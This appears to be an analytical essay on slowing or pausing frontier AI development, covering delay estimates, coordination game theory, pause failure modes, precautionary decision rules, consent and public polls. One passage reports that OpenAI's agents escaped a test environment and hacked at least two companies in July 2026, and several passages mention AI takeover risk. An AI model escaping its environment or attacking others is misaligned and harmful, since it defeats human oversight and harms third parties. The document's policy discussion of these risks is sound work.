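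Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues probably won't postpone dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research, and it is a median because the model's inputs are very uncertain. The number is so small largely because the run, when it starts, can use whatever researchers have improved in the meantime, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

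Measures that restrict research itself have larger estimated effects:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Each new model waits 14 days before helping with AI research | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| The same, but with a wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
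| At most 15% of computing power goes to making models more capable | 1 year until the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. The estimates in the middle rows assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Because each new model has to wait, the total delay can be longer than a single wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier said could greatly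 reduce the risk.

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Its example company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. The cap would move most of that to serving customers and to safety research, and auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean call the one-year estimate rough, and think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

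Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote in September that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h. After the announcement of the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and he still thinks the driver should stop the car.

Three extra days before dangerous AI arrives would lower the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points if the risk is 20% and safety improves by 10% a year. This estimate counts only the benefit of the later arrival. Six weeks of work on one model's alignment could also make that model safer, even if it arrives on almost the same day, and better security could keep a less careful developer from stealing the weights and catching up. No one has estimated either effect. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic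 had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the delay to hide that it was racing ahead.

The delay might also persuade rivals to slow down, which Dearnaley's example suggests could matter more than the delay itself. There are some signs that OpenAI might slow down, but they are not good evidence that it would do so because Anthropic had. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this forced the company to pause its training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since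 proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, but he wants the limits to apply to everyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think his proposal would help, though less than others.

### The case for slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an essay on Mowshowitz's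 blog, points out that this is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps everyone know that others see the need too.

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slowed down. Whether that is accurate depends on how bad the consequences of misaligned AGI would be. Suppose two equally careful developers can each race or go slowly. If only one races, it wins; otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The risk is 20% if the winner raced and 10% if both went slowly. Each developer values its own safe win at 10, and both the other's safe win and the status quo at 0.

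| Choices | Value to the first developer (severity 20) | Value to the first developer (severity 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Only the first races | 4 | −12 |
| Only the second races | −4 | −20 |
| Both race | 0 | −16 |

With a severity of 20, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would break an agreement to go slowly even if it were sure the other would keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. Once severity reaches 35, a developer no longer gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. With a severity of 100, a developer wants to race only if the other is racing. The two could still race because neither trusts the other, but each would keep an agreement if it could see the other keeping it.

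So the severity of a possible disaster can be a good reason to seek an agreement even when it is no reason for one developer to slow down alone. It also affects what the agreement needs. If every developer believes that disaster would be terrible and reasonably likely, reliable inspections may be enough. But a developer that doubts the danger will cheat if it can, and inspections won't stop it unless they lead to a penalty.

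### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AGI's benefits. They work through five main mechanisms, and critics have replied to most of them.

| Mechanism | Bostrom's examples | Critics' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves elsewhere | Less scrupulous developers, secret projects or the military continue | This is a failed pause, and doesn't show that going faster is safer |
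| The rules miss the real danger | Companies tick boxes instead of reducing risk | This too is a failed pause |
| Danger builds up | Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends; existing dangers last longer | A real pause would stop that progress too, and more advanced AI may add more danger than it removes |
| The politics backfire | A pause comes too early and discredits later ones; the economy suffers; AI companies unite against safety advocates | A pause in 2023 might have been too early, but not one in 2026; the economy doesn't depend on AGI; companies already resist |
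| The pause never ends | A temporary ban becomes permanent, or enforcing it leads towards totalitarian rule | Governments can lift it once there is agreement; they already control nuclear material without totalitarian rule |

Critics are right that a failed pause isn't an argument against a successful one. But governments can choose only whether to attempt a pause, so they have to consider how likely it is to fail and what happens if it does. Suppose a successful pause would cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, while a failed one would raise it to 25%. Attempting a pause would then lower the average risk if the chance of success were more than one in three. As in Dearnaley's example, that threshold doesn't depend on how bad a disaster would be.

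The build-up of better algorithms during a pause is harder to dismiss. Improving an algorithm takes far less equipment than a large data centre holds, so it is harder for inspectors to detect. Anthropic's delay is a small example, since it held up pretraining but let research continue. Bostrom warns that, in the extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

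Bostrom says a pause might never end because people could keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they think "not today". This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few decades, each generation may choose to wait again. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if one developer or an international body controls the launch.

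### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading developer could use up its lead taking extra precautions, a government could impose a moratorium, or countries could agree on a prohibition.

| | Leader uses up its lead | National moratorium | International prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | One company | One government | All countries able to build AGI |
| How long can it last? | Until a rival catches up | Longer, but foreign rivals continue | Potentially indefinitely |
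| Where might work continue? | At rival companies | Abroad, or in an exempt military programme | In secret, or in countries that refuse to join |
| What if it lasts too long? | It ends by itself | The government has to lift it | There is nowhere else to build AGI |
| What new danger does it create? | Very little, if the lead is real | Militarization, or a leader using AI to seize power | A global enforcement system that could become oppressive |

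Bostrom finds the first option relatively attractive. A developer that is three months ahead can spend those months on safety without letting anyone overtake it, so it avoids the problem in Dearnaley's example. If it finds clear evidence of danger, it might also persuade the next company to stop. But Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. A company that overestimates its lead could let a rival overtake it.

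A national moratorium would last longer and bind every company in the country. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a popular movement against AI forces it on them. Governments could instead allow AGI once it meets a safety standard. He thinks this may be better in theory, but precise criteria are hard to write.

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that China would win. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a temporary halt today with very little preparation. A gentler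 option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Only an international agreement could delay AGI by many years, but it is also the option most likely to become permanent. With good verification and no military exemptions, it would avoid some of the dangers of a national moratorium. Bostrom also considers a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. This would leave other countries free to continue, but it would be much easier to end.

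Amodei wants international coordination too, but Lifland reads him as thinking that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. There may also be little time to negotiate. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. *AI 2040* describes the AI Futures Project's preferred scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

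Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China's government seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

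## When the probabilities cannot be trusted

The calculations so far all need a value for p, the probability of misalignment, and nobody has a reliable one. The estimates of concerned experts and sceptics differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some people conclude that we should stop weighing outcomes by their probabilities and avoid the worst one. On that view, severity alone determines how much caution is warranted, because no other outcome of building AGI is as bad as it killing everyone.

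Following Frank Knight (1921), economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein suggests that the same may be true of a probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

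### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they don't need probabilities. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, with option A you either get $100 or are shot, and with option B you either get $50 or a slap on the wrist. The rule favours B, which seems right if you have no idea how likely you are to be shot.

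Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, often gives poor advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even though the second could yield 15. Sunstein points out that maximin could also ruin a society that faced a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability. After paying to eliminate the first few, the society might have nothing left for dangers that were extremely bad but not catastrophic, and 90% likely.

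In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner therefore limits the rule to special cases, building on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
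3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes. (The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable.)
4. The threats are credible.

Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met these conditions. Sunstein remarks that the example of the crops now looks badly dated, which is a reason to be careful when applying the conditions to another new technology.

### Whether AGI meets the conditions

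The threat from AGI is credible enough to meet the fourth condition. There is a plausible account of how misalignment would arise, and milder failures have already happened.

The first condition holds only in part. Forecasters can't defend a precise number, but most would rule out some values. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and he thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation. When people know only a range, they can check whether all of it lies on one side of the break-even risk. The table does this for a payoff of 10, comparing building AGI with never building it. The last range runs from the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe to the concerned experts', and I treat both estimates as values of p.

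| Range for p | Severity 1 (break-even 91%) | Severity 100 (break-even 9%) | Severity 10,000 (break-even 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Build | Build | Don't build |
| 12–60% | Build | Don't build | Don't build |
| 0.12–20% | Build | Unclear | Don't build |

If the harm is severe enough relative to the payoff, we can therefore decide against building AGI without a reliable probability. At a severity of 10,000, even the sceptics' estimate of the probability is too high to justify building it. This is still an ordinary expected-value calculation, but with a range of probabilities instead of a single number, so a large enough payoff can also justify building it.

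The second condition is the hardest for AGI to meet. A rich person who benefits little from extra money might care little about faster growth, but people dying of diseases that an aligned AGI could cure care a great deal about the gains. Sunstein makes the same objection more generally, warning that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also lose "extraordinary gains" in health and safety as well as money. A short delay meets the condition more easily than a ban because it gives up less.

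Gardiner applies the condition loosely to climate change. He grants that cutting emissions is expensive in absolute terms but says the cost is manageable, especially compared with the potential damage. By that standard, AGI qualifies if the payoff is small compared with the severity, so the test again depends on the ratio in the break-even formula. The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a stricter reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about extinction has a break-even risk of zero.

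As for the third condition, nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, but it is less clear that not building AGI guarantees an acceptable minimum. Without AGI, everyone alive today would eventually die, and a war or pandemic might still end humanity.

Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, gives some weight to lost benefits. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in the same circumstances, and people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Their regret is the severity if they build AGI and it is misaligned, and the payoff if they don't build it and it would have been aligned. So they should build if the payoff is larger than the severity, which is the answer they would get by setting p at 50%. They would build with Bostrom's payoff of 1,360 years and severity of 40 years, but not with a payoff of 10 and a severity of 100.

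Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every outcome as equally likely when nobody knows the probabilities. For AGI, the value of p would then depend on how the outcomes are divided. With two outcomes, aligned and misaligned, p is 50%. If we split the misaligned outcome into extinction and survival, there are three outcomes and p rises to 67%, although nobody has learned anything new.

### When not building is also dangerous

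If refusing to build AGI might also end in catastrophe, a rule against risking catastrophe forbids both choices. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this its main objection to precautionary principles in general. Because there are risks on every side, taking precautions against all of them rules out every step, "including no step at all".

Maximin fails in a similar way. Suppose an engineered pandemic might kill everyone if nobody builds AGI, and an aligned AGI would prevent it. The worst outcome is then extinction whether or not people build AGI, so maximin doesn't favour either option. A single company faces the same tie if a rival might launch a misaligned AGI in its place. Adding an outcome worse than extinction could break the tie, but the decision would then depend entirely on the worst thing anyone could imagine.

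One reply is to count only threats that meet some minimum of plausibility. The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible, where a plausible threat is one supported by scientific arguments, such as those based on precedent or coherence with what we already know. This test excludes the idea that aliens will destroy us unless we build AGI, but not nuclear war or engineered diseases, so the tie between building AGI and not building it remains. The test also reintroduces probability, since, as Sunstein notes, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about how likely it is.

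A rough comparison of the likelihoods works better. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 10% over a century. Someone who can only place the risk of extinction from AGI between 20% and 80% can still say that building AGI now is more likely to end humanity this century than not building it, but someone whose range is 2% to 30% can't say which is more dangerous. A ten-year delay is easier to judge, because it has to lower the risk from AGI by only about one percentage point to make up for the background risk over those ten years.

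Sunstein's own principle, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is weaker than maximin. It holds that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may put off precautions that have immediate costs and distant benefits, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Only the third involves Knightian uncertainty, since the first two concern mistakes in how people weigh outcomes. A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), adds that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AGI, that could mean paying now for the inspectors and legal powers a government would need to halt a training run.

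In 2024 Sunstein suggested that when probabilities are missing, people should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. He favours maximin when the worst case is far worse and the loss is small. He also tells regulators to consider the best cases, which may promise "miracles". Where catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and if people take too many precautions, "so be it". Excessive precautions are easy to accept if they cost only money, but harder to accept if they delay a cure and people die waiting for it.

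### Giving the worst case extra weight

People can also give the worst case more weight without letting it decide everything. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is ambiguity-aversion, where people who can't settle on a probability decide as if the unfavourable probabilities were correct. The other is risk-avoidance, where people give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution.

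Suppose a government's advisers put p between 1% and 20%, and the break-even risk is 9%. An ambiguity-averse government acts as if p were 20% and doesn't build. Its decision depends on the most pessimistic adviser it takes seriously, so one new adviser could reverse it.

A risk-avoidant government can use a single estimate. Building AGI leads at worst to −100, and with probability 1 − p it leads to something 110 better. Expected value multiplies that improvement by 1 − p. A risk-avoidant government gives it less weight, for example by using (1 − p)² instead. Building is then better than the status quo only if

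(1 − p)² × 110 > 100.

This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 9% to about 4.7%. The same adjustment lowers the 97% in Bostrom's go/no-go model to 83%. Strong risk aversion therefore makes people more cautious in both cases, but it changes the answer much less than the disagreement about payoff and severity does.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how the worst cases can dominate even when people calculate expected value. Extreme events are rare, so we have little data about them. If we knew that outcomes followed a bell curve, and exactly how spread out they were, we could safely ignore the extremes. But we have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, and it might be larger than we think. Allowing for this produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of a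 disaster falls fairly slowly as the size of the disaster increases.

The harm may grow faster than the probability falls. If s is the scale of a disaster, its harm in Weitzman's model grows roughly like e^s while its probability falls like 1/s^n, where n is larger the more we know. The contribution of disasters of scale s is then proportional to

e^s / s^n.

With n at 10, e^x/x^n falls from 2.7 at a scale of x = 1 to about 0.000002 at x = 10, then rises to about 53,000 at x = 50 and keeps growing without limit. The extremes therefore matter, even though they seem not to if we look only at scales up to 10. More knowledge means a larger n, which delays the growth but can't prevent it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It implies that people should give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee slightly more in the future.

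Since nobody would do that, Weitzman limits how bad a disaster can be by giving survival a finite value. The answer then depends heavily on that value. The table shows what share of consumption people should give up to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The bottom row is Weitzman's, and the others use the same formula.

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
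|---|---|
| 6 (a year of life in Jones's model) | 3% |
| 100 (Weitzman's rough value for one person's life) | 33% |
| 1,000 (a possible value per person for civilization) | 83% |

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He shows that a simplified version holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the tail was fat enough only if people were more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. Those falls had causes such as wars and swings in commodity prices, so they are weak evidence about an event that has never happened.

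Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. If it were, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that people can remove the infinity by capping the loss, but their conclusions will still depend on where they put the cap. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, found support for the theorem in one of three climate models, when the discount rate was low.

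Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, but the infinite result doesn't apply to human extinction. It depends on losses that can keep growing, as climate damage could in principle. Extinction can happen only once, and for people alive today the loss is limited to the rest of their lives. Extinction from AGI also isn't in the far tail of most forecasts, since many people give it a probability of several per cent. Only outcomes worse than extinction, which have no obvious limit, could produce ever larger losses like Weitzman's.

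His point about the cap does apply here. If only people alive today count, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total. In the long future assumed earlier, the loss is 10³² years of life. Estimating p more carefully doesn't settle which of these figures to use.

One of Nordhaus's criticisms of the dismal theorem also applies to misalignment. He points out that the theorem contains no policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on how much to spend on deflecting asteroids, however terrible they were. Likewise, the severity of misalignment has no bearing on how much to spend on a measure that does nothing to prevent or soften it.

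### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with an enormous number of happy years. However small a probability you give the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Critics charge that the case against AGI works the same way. With 10³² years of future life at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outweighs everything AGI could do for people alive today. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of huge outcomes determine a decision.

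Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He guesses that the chance is more than one in 10³⁰. With Bostrom's largest estimates of how many people could exist in the future, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths, so by this reasoning nobody could ever cross a street. Häggström now considers future generations an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, because by 2030 AI might kill people who are already alive.

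It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that avoids fanaticism without other drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept. The next ticket is worth 100 years and is again only 0.1% less likely to work. Each trade seems wise, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

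Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three flaws:

- It is reckless, which means that it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something vast enough.
- It is timid, which means that at some point it allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

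Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and timid if there is one. The same problem arises for losses. A limit on how bad outcomes can get would stop severity from outweighing every other consideration, but Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially hard to believe, because another year of misery doesn't seem less bad just because it follows many others. So a person can reasonably reject fanaticism, but only by accepting another conclusion that seems wrong.

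### Small changes to a large risk

Most people who worry about AGI don't think the risk is tiny, so they don't need to solve this paradox to defend their concern. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is only about one in 8,000, and that is enough to justify wearing a seat belt. A 10% risk from AGI is far higher, and even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 800. The charge of fanaticism applies only to people who think the risk is far smaller than this and would still base the decision on it.

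The worry about very small probabilities is harder to dismiss when the question is whether to adopt one particular measure. A delay of three days might lower the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points, and one person's vote or donation would change it by far less. Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities altogether. Whether this rules out such small contributions depends on which probability people apply it to. If a law lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%, extinction is far too likely to ignore either way, so the reduction counts. But the chance that the law makes the difference between survival and extinction is only one in a million, and someone who applied the rule to that chance might ignore the law's effect.

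The first way of applying the proposal is better, because small contributions can add up. Suppose a campaign by a million people would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person lowers the risk by one in 100 million. If they all ignored changes that small, nobody would take part, and the risk would not fall. The mugger's promise is different, because a million people who handed over their wallets would still have almost no chance of being repaid.

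A small effect is also more likely to have the wrong sign. Suppose someone is 51% confident that a measure lowers the risk by one in a million, and 49% confident that it raises the risk by the same amount. On average, the measure lowers the risk by one in 50 million. If the catastrophe would be severe enough, this still seems to justify a large sacrifice. But if the two percentages should be reversed, the measure raises the risk by the same amount on average.

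## Consent and fixed limits on risk

When a risk threatens everyone, some people would set conditions that must be met before anyone weighs the possible gains and losses. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, and a chemical plant may not expose its neighbours to a high risk of death, however useful its products. Similarly, someone could hold that nobody may launch AGI without permission from the people it might kill, or at a risk above some fixed limit, however large the payoff.

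### Asking everyone's permission

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge asks the passengers first, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk. He sees a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Three Manhattan Project physicists studied whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test anyway, in secret.

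Medicine deals with risky decisions by requiring the patient's informed consent. Häggström considers two ways of extending this rule to AGI and rejects both. If every person can veto the project, one refusal among eight billion would stop it. The same rule would have prevented much of the technology that has made people richer. If people can't veto the project, some bear the risk without having agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

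Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He would want this even if AGI were safe, because he expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks more specifically for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

A majority vote may be the fairest way to make a decision that binds everyone, but it differs from medical consent. A patient who agrees to surgery accepts a risk to their own life, while a majority that votes for AGI also accepts the risk on behalf of those who voted against it and children who couldn't vote. A vote to wait has the same problem, because some of the people who voted for an early launch will die during the delay. Voters would also have to weigh the outcomes themselves, since they need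 some basis for their choice.

### What people want and what is good for them

Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people instead of asking what they want. Häggström cares about future generations, for example, and Bostrom's models leave them out. A defender of the models could say that people are confused about their own preferences and would agree with Bostrom if they thought harder. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people a chance of much longer lives.

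Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences might differ from their interests. They may disagree with him about how dangerous AGI is, care about a grandchild or future generations, or want glory or profit. They may also misunderstand what is good for them, or say what sounds respectable. Only some of these reasons involve a mistake. A person can want humanity to outlive them without being confused, and a policy that ignores this wish doesn't give them what they want.

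Bostrom didn't discuss consent in the paper. Replying to Kulveit's complaint about the surgery comparison, he said he expects the decision about AGI to come from processes that aren't "maximally legitimate", so the main question may be how people can nudge the outcome. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation but a weak reason to leave out consent, since people could try to make the process itself more legitimate.

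### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

One of the commenters on Bostrom's paper tests his simplest model with a grim comparison. The model measures a launch by average years of life, and a footnote in the paper allows readers to interpret the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore can't distinguish between these two options:

| | Gamble | Sacrifice |
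|---|---|---|
| What happens | A 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years | 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live 1,400 years |
| Average years of life per person | 42 | 42 |
| Chance that humanity survives | 3% | 100% |
| Do some people die so that others can live longer? | No | Yes |

Both options give people a higher life expectancy than the 40 years they can expect without AGI, so under the model either one is better than doing nothing. But nearly everyone would find the sacrifice monstrous. The commenter argues that the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the sacrifice leaves 240 million survivors who could rebuild. If we refuse the sacrifice, we should also refuse the gamble.

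Bostrom replied that the model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and pointed to his more elaborate models. The commenter answered that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, then in the version of the model that allows waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%. Launching at that risk has the same expected death toll as deliberately killing about 2.5 billion people.

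Bostrom also gave two reasons for treating the options differently. The first is that actively killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good or bad. This is persuasive when the risk is small, but much less so at 97%, where the person launching AGI expects to kill everyone. The second reason is equality. Everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, whereas choosing victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance but still leave some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life.

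If a lottery decides who dies in the sacrifice, each person has a 3% chance of a very long life under either option, so anyone who cares only about themselves should be equally willing to consent to either. But to carry out the sacrifice, somebody has to kill the 7.8 billion people who lose the draw, most of whom would by then withdraw their consent if they could. I think the sacrifice seems more horrifying mostly for this reason and because it uses some people's deaths to benefit others.

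Equality and the wrongness of killing count against the sacrifice, while humanity's survival counts against the gamble, so the comparison doesn't prove that the gamble is worse. It does show that two options with the same average years of life can differ in very important ways, which is enough reason not to use the 97% as a limit on acceptable risk.

### The deaths that a delay would cause

Nobody has agreed to die while waiting for AGI either. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He also argues that putting other people at risk without their permission can't be wrong in itself, because we do so whenever we drive to work or talk to someone when we might have the flu. He thinks that people who argue about which risks are small enough have accepted that only the consequences matter.

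A person can believe that everyone has a right not to be exposed to more than a certain risk of death. They need a number to set that limit, but needing one doesn't commit them to raising it whenever someone offers a larger benefit.

A more direct reply to Decker is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In an online exchange about whether to speed up AI, one participant said that if he died of cancer because someone had blocked the development of a cure, that person would have harmed him. A critic replied that the disease would be responsible. The critic argued that a patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure, or the agency that refused the scientist a grant. The first participant answered that a government that forces AI companies to pause is less like the retired scientist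 than like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

He is right that a compulsory pause isn't merely a failure to help. But the surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, who wants it. A closer comparison is a factory that makes a cancer drug and also releases a gas that might kill the whole town. If the government closes the factory, some patients will die whom the drug would have saved, but hardly anyone would say that the government had killed them. People might still call the closure a terrible mistake if the gas turned out to be almost harmless and the drug would have saved thousands.

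The distinction between causing and allowing deaths is a reason to give extra weight to deaths from a failed launch, but it doesn't determine how much. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest acceptable risk is 97% if the two kinds of death count equally. It falls to 77% if a death caused by AGI counts ten times as much as one that AGI could have prevented, to 25% if it counts a hundred times as much, and to 3.3% at a thousand times. Extra weight has the same effect as greater severity, and a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. Only someone who thinks that no benefit could justify the risk needs a fixed limit.

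### What people say they would accept

Decker believes that people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. No survey cited here covers that trade, but three US surveys cover views on the pace of AI: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov poll (2026) for *The Economist*, and a Fox News poll of voters. An Australian survey, described in Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), covers specific risks.

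| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | Americans | Much the same | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents, 66% of Republicans. Overall, 22% about right and 1% too slowly |
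| Fox News | US voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Noetel, 2025 survey | 933 Australians | Would you support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% yes |
| Noetel, 2025 survey | 933 Australians | Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years? | Half would not |

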